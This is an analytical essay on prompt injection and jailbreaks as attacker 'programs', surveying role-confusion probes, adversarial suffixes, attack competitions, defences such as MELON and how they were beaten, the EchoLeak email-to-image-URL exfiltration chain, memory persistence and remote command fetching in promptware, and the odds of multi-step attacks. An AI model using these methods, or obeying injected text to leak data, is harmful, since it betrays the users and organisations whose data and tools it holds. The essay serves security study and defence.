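The provider's software tags each part of the text in a chatbot's context window by role: the developer's directions (system), the user's words, the model's reasoning, its replies, or the output of a tool, such as a web page. The model is meant to follow instructions in user tags but not those in tool tags. An outsider can't normally add a real tag, because the software converts any tag they write into ordinary characters.

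Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of these roles. They took neutral passages from the web, put an identical copy of each passage in each of the five kinds of tag, and recorded the numbers that the model's middle layers produced. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to work out the tag from these numbers. Because the copies differed only in their tags, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token t with internal numbers h_t, the probe gives a score for the user role,

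Userness(t) = P(t is in user tags | h_t),

and similar scores for the other four roles.

Ye and colleagues first used the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85 per cent on the reasoning score, and the user's words scored 3 per cent. The reasoning still averaged 83 per cent without any tags, when it should have lost its high score. When the researchers put the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning again averaged 85 per cent, and its Userness was only 2 per cent.

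They also tested four open models on 200 real conversations. When they moved the users' words into tool tags, the words still averaged 76 to 88 per cent Userness, depending on the model, and their score for the tool role never exceeded 20 per cent. The models were inferring the speaker more from style than from tags. Text also scored lower for the system role the later it came, even when the researchers inserted more system tags. This may be why models give less weight to long directions from a developer.

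In tests on six leading models of 2025, text that imitated a trusted source raised compliance with harmful requests from almost nothing to about 60 per cent. The probe scores predicted which attempts would succeed before the model wrote its first token. In one set of 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9 per cent in the group with the least role confusion to 90 per cent in the group with the most. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, it rose from 2 to 70 per cent. Rewording the imitations to make the same argument in a different style cut their success rate from 61 to 10 per cent, which suggests that style helps cause the failure.

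Ye and colleagues call prompt injection "state poisoning", and their study is direct evidence that something goes wrong in a model's internal state. But this state may not be weird in Dullien's sense, and the more completely the model confuses a stranger's command with the user's, the less the attack resembles a weird machine. If both commands put the model in exactly the same internal state, that state has a counterpart in the intended machine, which is the state where the user has asked for the action. The model has then gone from one sane state to another by an unintended step, which is the gap that Paykin and colleagues found in Dullien's definition.

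In practice the confusion seems to be incomplete. The users' words still scored between 9 and 20 per cent for the tool role after the researchers had moved them. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) also found signs that a model can detect an attack and comply anyway. It tested five open models as a company's customer service agent on 300 queries, some of which contained attacks. In the main test model, a probe could detect attacks from the early layers. Intervening in those layers hardly ever changed whether the model complied, and interventions began to have an effect only at layer 19.

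If the model represented a piece of text as both an attack and a legitimate order, it would be in a weird state, because no state of the intended machine matches that combination. But the two studies measured different things in different tests, so they don't show that a model represents text both ways at once.

A model can also confuse roles without an attacker. In a later essay on the same research, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and then treats it as one. The resulting state can still be called weird, because Dullien's definition doesn't depend on how a state arose.

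The probe results come from open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the largest systems. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist their imitations, but they think these models have become more suspicious of such text without getting better at perceiving roles. They also cite a May 2026 test in which automated prompt injections succeeded 11 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4.

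### The comparison with memory corruption

In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) compare attacks on language models with older problems in computer security. (Safety fine-tuning is extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.) They argue that prompt injection resembles memory corruption because the attacker can write any valid input and the system has no clear boundary between code and data.

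The missing boundary is a real similarity. The attacker's freedom to choose the input is weaker evidence, because users of Dullien's flat-array server can also send any valid input and gain little from it. In the Princeton program, an overlong name overwrote a number, but nothing equivalent happens in the summariser, where the stranger's email stays in its proper place and the developer's directions above it remain intact.

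Role confusion is a closer parallel. In one of Popa and Wagner's exercises, an overflow changes the program's record of whether the user has logged in. An injected command similarly affects the model's representation of who is speaking. However, the C program stores the login status in one place, where a length check can protect it, while the model infers the speaker's identity from the text.

The history of repairs also differs. Programmers fix most memory errors one at a time, by correcting the faulty code. OpenAI had no faulty line of code to correct when a short, widely known sentence could override the developer's directions in its leading models. According to Williams-King and colleagues, this remained possible for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

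Some attacks on agents contain no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Jeong and Xing, 2026) describes attackers who disguise false data as trusted data, such as a file's identifier or the record of a message's origin. The agent follows its proper instructions but acts on the false data. Hu and colleagues' data-oriented attacks similarly change what a program computes without disturbing its control flow. An agent that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still be vulnerable unless it could also separate trusted from untrusted data.

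Memory corruption can still occur in the software around a model. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono) examines the parsers that turn a model's output into structured data and the tools that act on it. On one hosting service, about 21 per cent of requests involved structured output and 33 per cent involved tools. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write malformed output that exploits a flaw in the parser. Dullien's definition then applies without adjustment, but the weird machine is in the parser, and the model only delivers the program.

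### The developer's policy as the intended machine

An application's purpose doesn't help much with jailbreaks of a general chatbot, because the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is normally supposed to follow. The developer's policy on how the model should behave does cover jailbreaks. Villa and colleagues similarly describe prompt injection as input that overrides behaviour the developer defined in training and in the system prompt. Training can then be seen as an imperfect attempt to make the model imitate the policy, much as programming is an attempt to make a computer imitate the intended machine. Williams-King and colleagues point out that a model can act on many more inputs than fine-tuning can cover, and that a forbidden request may succeed in another language. Such inputs resemble paths through a program that the programmer overlooked.

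But a policy of this kind restricts the model's behavior without specifying which internal states it may be in. If weird states were defined as breaches of the policy, every weird state would be a security violation. None could be harmless, and the theory could no longer distinguish an exploitable system from one that merely makes mistakes. Dullien kept weird states and violations separate, so he could show that the flat array's weird states are of almost no use to an attacker.

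For instructions from the wrong source, role probes offer a way to restore the distinction between a weird state and a violation. One could call a state weird when the role the model perceives differs from the role in the tag, and count a violation only if the model then does something the policy forbids. In the agent tests by Ye and colleagues, 30 per cent of the attempts in the most confused group failed, so some of these weird states are harmless. Role probes wouldn't help with a jailbreak in which the model correctly perceives that the user is speaking and complies anyway.

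## Writing an attack versus searching for one

Whichever intended machine one chooses for a language model, the attacker's program is text, which the attacker can either write or search for. A written attack is one that someone composes from parts whose effects they can predict. Goodside wrote his attack on the translation bot in a sentence and knew what he wanted it to do before he sent it. A searched attack is an adversarial input that someone finds by optimisation or trial and explains afterwards, if at all. For example, some attackers have a computer try hundreds of thousands of inputs and keep whatever works.

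### Four tests

Appearance is a poor guide to the difference, because a search can turn up perfectly readable English. It is more useful to ask how far an input works as a program:

- Can the attacker predict its effect before trying it?
- Can the attacker give it a new goal without a new search?
- Do its parts combine, so that joining two working pieces gives something that does both jobs?
- Does it carry over to other models?

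Conventional exploits are usually predictable and easy to combine, but they often don't work on other targets, even another version of the same one. An attack that works on only one language model can still be a program, just as code that runs on only one kind of processor is. Whether an attack transfers mainly affects how much use the attacker gets from it.

### Reprogramming an image classifier

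The idea that an input could reprogram a neural network is older than prompt injection. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six classifiers that labelled the object in a photograph with one of 1,000 names and made them count squares instead. They placed a small picture of one to ten white squares in the middle of a larger image and surrounded it with coloured noise. They also assigned ten of the labels to the numbers one to ten, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

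If f is the function the classifier computes and g is the task the attacker wants done, the attack has the form

h_out(f(h_in(x))) = g(x),

where h_in puts the small picture x inside the frame and h_out translates the label into a number. The frame is the same for every picture, so the attacker doesn't need to know the answer in advance. Earlier attacks on classifiers had only caused mistakes or produced one output that the attacker had picked beforehand.

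With the right frame, the classifiers counted correctly in 97.6 to 99.99 per cent of cases. With other frames, they read handwritten digits with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and sorted small colour photographs into ten categories with 59 to 69 per cent accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues compared this to a weird machine, though they noted that the attacker gains no access to the computer running the network.

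They also explained why it can't work on a purely linear model. Such a model's output is a weighted sum,

v_x · x + v_θ · θ,

where θ is the frame and v_x and v_θ are the model's weights. Changing θ adds the same amount whatever the picture contains, so it can favour one label but can't change how the model processes the picture. In a deep network the frame and the picture interact, and the frame can therefore select a different function of the picture. A prompt does the same to a language model.

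The digit task worked equally well after the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit, so the classifiers weren't relying on a resemblance between digits and photographs. Training did matter, because of six networks with random weights, five reached only 10 to 45 per cent accuracy on the digits and one reached 93 per cent. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the low scores might simply be due to badly scaled weights. Whether random networks can be reprogrammed later became a central question in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), and the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues suggests they sometimes can.

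The frames were poor programs. Nobody could tell what one would do by looking at it. The researchers needed access to the network's weights, and they had to train a separate frame for each network and each task. They didn't test whether frames could be combined, but they suggested that an attacker might find inputs that make a network with memory carry out a few simple operations, such as raising or lowering a counter, and then compose these into larger programs. Such an attacker would search for the primitives and write the rest, roughly as exploit writers do.

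One set of weights could therefore do several unrelated jobs, but each job required a long search. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) groups this technique with numerical prompt tuning and written instructions as cases of one principle, in which people transform a model's inputs and reinterpret its outputs. The three methods differ greatly in how much work it takes to find the input.

### A suffix that makes a model comply

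Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used automated search to attack chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. They searched for a 20-token suffix that, when added to a request, would make the model begin its reply by agreeing. A model that began this way usually went on to answer.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" describes a suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The suffix worked on 98 of 100 new requests, and one optimised for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84. An attacker can therefore change the goal by typing a different request before the same suffix, without a new search. In programming terms, the suffix is a single instruction, "comply", and the request is its operand. But an attacker who wanted a different kind of effect,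 such as making the model output an exact string, had to search again.

The suffixes also worked on commercial models that the researchers could access only through public interfaces. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
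| With one suffix, optimised on four open models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of these suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Joining suffixes directly tests whether the parts combine, and the results were inconsistent. It made the attack much stronger on GPT-3.5 but weaker on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. GPT-4 more often failed to understand the long input and asked what the user meant. It is also hard to predict how well a suffix will work on other models. The suffixes became more effective against other models during the first half of the optimisation and less effective during the second, apparently because they had overfitted to the models used in the search.

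Some of the requests still failed on GPT-3.5, even with the instruction that the search had found, which nobody could have written. One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request in ordinary language, and nearly all of them succeeded.

### Unreadable copies of readable prompts

Search can also find an input that imitates a prompt someone has written. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 harmless prompts, such as a request to describe how stars form, and had Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each. For each prompt, they then searched for another string of tokens that made the same replies as likely as possible. These strings, which they called evil twins, were mostly nonsense with a few recognisable words.

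To measure how closely a prompt p imitates the original prompt p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p*, p) = the average of log P(r | p*) − log P(r | p),

taken over replies r that the model gives to p*. It is zero if the two prompts make every reply equally likely. For the prompt about stars, the twin scored 4.4. GPT-4, which had seen the 100 replies and had to guess the prompt, came up with a sensible question that scored 16.3. Over all 100 prompts, a search that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess in about 92 per cent of cases.

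A prompt therefore doesn't have to make sense to people to have a specific effect on a model. The attacker knows the effect in advance only because they chose the prompt to imitate. They can't learn it by reading the twin, and they need a new search for each new goal. They also can't treat the tokens as separate parts, since replacing some at random damaged a twin more than the original, even when the replaced tokens looked like junk.

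The twins transferred fairly well to other models. GPT-4 judged whether the replies answered the original prompt, and gave the top mark to 71 of the 100 on Vicuna-7B, the model used for the search, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 itself and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. In a family of models that differed only in size, twins from larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but less well in the other direction.

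An evil twin gives an attacker no new ability, because the readable prompt already had the same effect. The search works like a compiler, turning a finished program into unreadable code that may help an attacker get past a filter.

### Attacks in plain language

*Ignore Previous Prompt* reported that even attackers with little skill could use early written attacks against GPT-3. Models and defences have since improved, so a better test is whether written attacks still work against systems designed to stop them.

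*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add warnings to the prompt or train the model on known attacks, while others filter its inputs or check for interference with a secret signal. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time by adapting their attacks to each one.

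They also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios they could compare the participants with an automated attack. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated attack, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them might try a scenario that the automated attack tried only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

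Even the automated attack was closer to writing than to searching for suffixes. A language model proposed an injection in ordinary language, read what the target did, and revised it. Successful attacks took a median of 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 110 in the hardest combination of model and defence.

One of the automated attack's successes was against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without knowing how the defence worked. After the researchers gave the attacking model a description of MELON, it soon wrote injections containing a condition that made the target behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent. Conditions are a basic part of programs,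 and the attacking model combined one with the rest of its injection for a stated reason and got the intended effect.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing these defences is more like computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular target, than like research on image classifiers, where simple algorithms had far outperformed people.

A larger competition gives better evidence on whether an attack can be reused for new goals and on other models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An injection succeeded only if it made an agent do something harmful and kept the user from noticing. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own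 control panel. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. To change the goal, the participant only had to change a sentence or a few words.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an easier target, worked on Opus 4.5. So an attacker who can write attacks for the hardest target gets attacks for the easier ones with little extra work.

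The results of an attack are still hard to predict. Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had beaten, although attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A primitive that works half the time is a poor instruction by the standards of conventional exploits. The evidence on combining strategies is also mixed. The average attempt used about four of 27 recognisable strategies, but attempts that included the most successful one, fake reasoning in the model's own style, still succeeded only 4.3 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't measure whether strategies that work separately work better together.

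The effect of a written input is sometimes regular enough to plot. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that as an attacker adds demonstrations to a long prompt, the likelihood of a forbidden reply rises according to a power law. However, *PANDAS* (2025) found no consistent gain from extra demonstrations on models with about 8 billion parameters.

### What a new goal costs

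Suppose an attacker spends a fixed amount F on finding a method and a further amount m on each goal. Then N goals cost

F + Nm,

or F/N + m per goal. If every goal needs its own search, m is nearly as large as F and the attacker saves little by having many goals. If the attacker has a reusable program, m is small and the cost per goal falls towards it.

The table compares measured effort, but the units differ. An attacker can run an evaluation on their own copy of a model much more easily than they can query a company that may close their account.

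| Attack | Cost of finding it | Cost of another goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame that makes a classifier count squares | 20 million training images | 24 million for digits, 90 million for photographs |
| Suffix for one request | 256,000 evaluations | the same again |
| Suffix for 25 requests at once | up to 6.4 million evaluations | about one query |
| Injection revised by a language model | median of 13 to 110 queries | the same again, if it starts afresh |
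| Injection written by competitors | about 31 attempts per success | a few words, plus an unknown number of attempts |

The frames are the clearest case of a large m. The figures are for one classifier, Inception V3, and are the number of training steps multiplied by the number of images in each step. Elsayed and colleagues already had their method when they went on to the digits and photographs, but this didn't reduce the computation either search needed.

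Searching doesn't always keep m high, however. Zou and colleagues used 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations, to find a suffix for one request. Repeating this for 100 requests would take 25.6 million evaluations. Optimising one suffix on 25 requests together takes at most 25 × 256,000 = 6.4 million, since each candidate needs testing on up to 25 requests, and the suffix then works on nearly any new request to the same model. The shared search takes fewer evaluations once the attacker has more than 25 goals, because the suffix can be reused even though nobody can read it.

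Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later did something similar to commercial safeguards in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). Finding an input that got past the filters protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 660,000 queries and cost $330. Finding one for GPT-5's input filter took 800,000 queries and cost $210. Both inputs worked on questions that the search had not used. These prices leave out the months of development, which were probably most of F. The researchers also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and a human-written jailbreak to overcome the models' own refusals. By comparison, about 3,700 hours of human effort against an earlier version of the Claude filters had produced one jailbreak that worked on every test question.

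For written attacks, F varies with the target. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a success took about 12 attempts on average against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. The value of m is harder to establish because the 63 similar attacks include only the successes, so nobody outside the competition knows how many adaptations failed.

Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts to find a good template, and each attempt to adapt it to a new goal works half the time, so each goal takes two more attempts on average. Twenty goals then take 200 + 20 × 2 = 240 attempts, compared with 4,000 if the attacker starts afresh each time. If only one adaptation attempt in 20 works, the total is still only 600.

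The competition gives limited evidence that reuse saves this much effort. For most models, successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts, so the average number of attempts per success didn't fall as participants gained experience. But for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes suddenly came faster when participants found templates that worked widely. Participants also chose their own targets and could move on to harder ones, which may have hidden some of the benefit of reuse.

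F has risen for some models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system AISI tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported a rise from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

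A higher F adds the most time per goal when an attacker has only one goal. If the time to find a method rises from 10 minutes to 400, an attacker with one goal spends six and a half more hours on it, but an attacker with 100 goals spends about four more minutes on each. To slow the second attacker much, a defender has to increase m, for example by making the method stop working soon after its first use.

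### Where writing and searching overlap

Written attacks also involve much trial and error. *Gandalf the Red* describes an online game that collected 279,000 attacks from its players. In the competition by Nasr and colleagues, fewer than 1 per cent of entries succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with one of the defences, compared with 44 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates somewhat understate the participants' skill, because prizes for the shortest attack encouraged people to keep trimming attacks that already worked. Even so, someone who rewords an injection until it succeeds is searching, though the process is also partly writing because the person has some reason to expect the next version to do better.

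An attacker can do without such reasons and still forecast the cost. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that tries random variations of a request until one works. If S is the share of requests that succeed within k tries, the results closely fit

−log S = a · k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. The fit allowed the researchers to forecast the attack's performance from a tenth as many samples. They could predict how many tries they would need without being able to predict which variation would work.

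*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this pattern to differences between goals. If one try has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Reaching a 90 per cent chance takes 22 tries when p is one in ten and about 2,300 when p is one in a thousand. The power law arises because a few goals have extremely small values of p. For this kind of attack, m therefore varies between goals, and the hardest goals account for most of the tries.

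Whether an attack also works on other models doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds either. The suffixes from Zou and colleagues worked on several commercial models, while most of the written injections that beat Qwen3 VL 235B failed on more resistant models. The clearest advantage of writing an attack is that the attacker can easily change its goal. A suffix can only make a model comply with the request before it, but someone who writes an injection can ask for any action the agent can take and attach conditions to it.

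Models that write attacks make the boundary even less clear. In the automated attack by Nasr and colleagues, a model wrote readable injections, but it found the successful ones by repeated trial. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote the search algorithms. The agents started with a library of existing methods and their results, then developed new ones without human help. Against an open safety model from OpenAI, the new algorithms succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time, compared with at most 50 per cent for more than 30 existing methods. Algorithms developed on unrelated models also worked against a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The inputs such an algorithm finds may be unreadable and useless for any other goal, but the algorithm is a reusable program, and the attacker no longer needs the skill to write it.

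## What an injected program can do inside an agent

The effect of an attacker's text depends on the system that reads it. Goodside's sentence only made the translation bot print a taunt, because the bot could only print text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks on models that can also search the web, read email and call other software. It covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions in a web page, email or document for somebody else's model to retrieve.

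Greshake and colleagues built mock products around OpenAI's models, because few real ones existed when they started. They gave these prepared web pages, a mailbox, an address book and a small memory. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open. In one test, hidden text directed the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about plans for the next day, then about the journalist's work and pen name, and later offered a link with the journalist's real name scrambled inside it.

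The hidden text stated a goal and left the model to work out the steps, whereas NSO's developers needed more than 70,000 commands to make an image decoder do their arithmetic. The drawback for the attacker is that they can't predict which steps the model will take.

In the mock applications, one injected text got the model to save part of the attack in its memory. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation, and then it followed the saved instructions again. Other texts made the model fetch new instructions from the attacker's server or email the injected text to other people. Greshake and colleagues likened these attacks to running "arbitrary code". Their tests are better evidence for the separate parts than for a whole attack, since some started with a model already under the attacker's control. Their attack on a code-writing assistant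 was also much less effective inside larger programs.

### Tools, memory and loops

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe an agent's work as a cycle. The agent receives its prompts, may look up documents, and may reason about what to do. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it. Other software runs the tool, the result goes into the context window, and the cycle repeats.

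An agent's tools let the model's output change things outside the conversation, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. The agent runs in a loop, and because the model reads each result before choosing the next action, it can also follow conditional instructions. Schuurmans had to build a loop and an external memory around a model to make it a universal computer, and agent developers routinely supply both. An outsider who adds text doesn't control the loop, but the text can influence every later cycle for as long as it stays in the context window.

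Sometimes the user's own task already makes the agent's actions depend on outside text. People ask agents to follow the instructions in a configuration file, or to choose between two actions based on a document's contents. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks. Because the user has authorised the agent to act on that text, an attacker may only have to change it.

Memory lets an attack outlast one conversation. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of persistence. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text sits in a mailbox, calendar or document store, and the model reads it only when a search retrieves it. In retrieval-independent persistence, the attacker gets the text into the assistant's own long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories", which the product adds to every later conversation. This guarantees that the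 model will read the text again. Brodt and colleagues say it guarantees that the attack becomes active again, but the model may still not obey the text.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025, and its researcher Itay Ravia described the attack in detail in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

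The untrusted text entered by email, which anyone could send. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched for relevant material and could retrieve the stranger's email. The researchers made this more likely by writing one long email with sections on many common workplace topics, each containing the same instructions. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed these because they read like a request to the human recipient.

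Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so the email's author could use that access without an account at the company. Ravia calls this a scope violation, in which untrusted text causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

The instructions told Copilot to pick the most sensitive item it could see and include it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data out. Two more defences should have prevented this. One removed links to outside sites but did not catch links written in a less common way. The other allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The employee saw at most a broken image. Ravia calls the ability to make the browser contact any approved site a "GET primitive", using "primitive" as exploit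 writers do.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed them in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. Copilot now strips such links and images from outside messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers. These changes restrict what reaches the model and what can leave, but they don't make the model better at telling instructions from information.

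People disagreed about how serious and how new the flaw was. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Ravia considered it the first practical attack of its kind, but Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of something researchers had already found in a dozen products. He calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

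The combination appeared again in Copilot a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that combined an injected instruction with two conventional web flaws and could steal emails and login codes after a single click. Microsoft has since patched it, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

EchoLeak gave the model a short program. In one reply, Copilot had to choose a secret, write it into a web address and leave the email out of its answer. The chain of bypasses around the model was longer, and the researchers had worked it out beforehand by studying Microsoft's filters and web services.

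### Programs and single commands

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They adapt the "kill chain", a list of stages that security teams use to describe an intrusion, and apply it to 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026. There are seven stages:

- initial access, when the text gets into the context window
- privilege escalation, when the model does something it should refuse
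- reconnaissance, when the model probes which files and tools are within reach
- persistence
- command and control, when the model fetches new orders from the attacker
- lateral movement to other agents, applications or users
- the attacker's final objective, such as stealing data

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three | Four | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
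| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

By this count, 22 of the 36 attacks reached at least four stages. The paper's abstract gives 21, and its introduction gives 15, which is the number for the last period alone. None of the attacks reached more than five stages.

A stage isn't the same as a step in a program, however. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack partly because the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. Any email would do the same, and this happened before the model had followed any instruction. If retrieval-dependent persistence isn't counted as a stage, the number of attacks with at least four stages falls from 22 to 17.

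A stricter test is whether the attack used the state, loops or conditions that an agent makes available. Five features in the paper's table would meet this test: a delayed trigger, a memory that every later session reads, copying to other agents or users, new instructions from the attacker, and probing the environment during the attack. Twelve of the 36 attacks have at least one of these features. The other 24 look more like single commands, though some may have involved several actions in a row.

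The Morris II worm of March 2024 is one of the twelve. It got email assistants to put copies of itself into outgoing messages, which then reached other people's assistants. In October 2024 another attack saved an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching commands from a page on GitHub, so the attacker could change the task at any time. Only one other attack, on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, had this kind of remote control, and only one of the 36 did any reconnaissance.

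Attackers have less need for elaborate injected programs once an agent can run code. In two of the cases, the injected text got the agent to install ordinary malware, which carried out the rest of the attack without the model. Roemer and colleagues described the same shortcut in conventional exploits, where a short chain of existing code can make it possible to run ordinary machine code.

The 36 cases don't show how common each type is among real attacks, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent examples. Many of these are researchers' demonstrations, and a demonstration with more stages is more likely to become prominent.

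### How reliable a long attack can be

Long injected programs are hard to carry out because each step may fail. A program of n independent steps, each with probability p of success, succeeds with probability pⁿ, so the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^k.

| Chance per step | Steps | One attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
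| 50% | 4 | 6% | 48% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 4 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 99% |
| 99% | 20 | 82% | over 99.9% |

A 20-step program has almost no chance of working if each step works half the time. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, an attacker who can try ten times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

The steps of a real attack are unlikely to be independent. Greshake and colleagues found that a model that had accepted an injected instruction usually kept following it for the rest of the conversation. It may be more realistic to separate the chance a that the model accepts the injected text from the chance r that it then gets each step right, so that the chance of completing n steps is a × rⁿ. If a is 50 per cent and r is 99 per cent, a 20-step attack succeeds 41 per cent of the time, and most failures happen because the model doesn't accept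 the injected text in the first place.

An agent can also correct its own mistakes. If a tool returns an error, the model usually receives it and can try again. One independent retry per step raises each step's chance of success from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance of completing 20 steps from 36 to 95 per cent. Retrying helps with mistyped addresses and failed searches, but less with refusals, because a model that has detected an attack will probably detect it again.

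The simplest way to make an attack reliable is to keep it short. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent, an email contained hidden instructions to find private data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, ShadowLeak's discoverers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests.

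Separate attempts aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38 per cent of cases after ten tries and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. The likely reason, as with repeated jailbreaks, is that some scenarios are far harder than others.

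Repeated attempts also risk discovery. If a filter or a user notices each attempt with probability q, the chance that k attempts all go unnoticed is (1 − q)^k. If q is 10 per cent, ten attempts have only a 35 per cent chance of all going unnoticed. Long programs are even more exposed, because an attempt that fails at the fifteenth step has already left fourteen actions in the logs.

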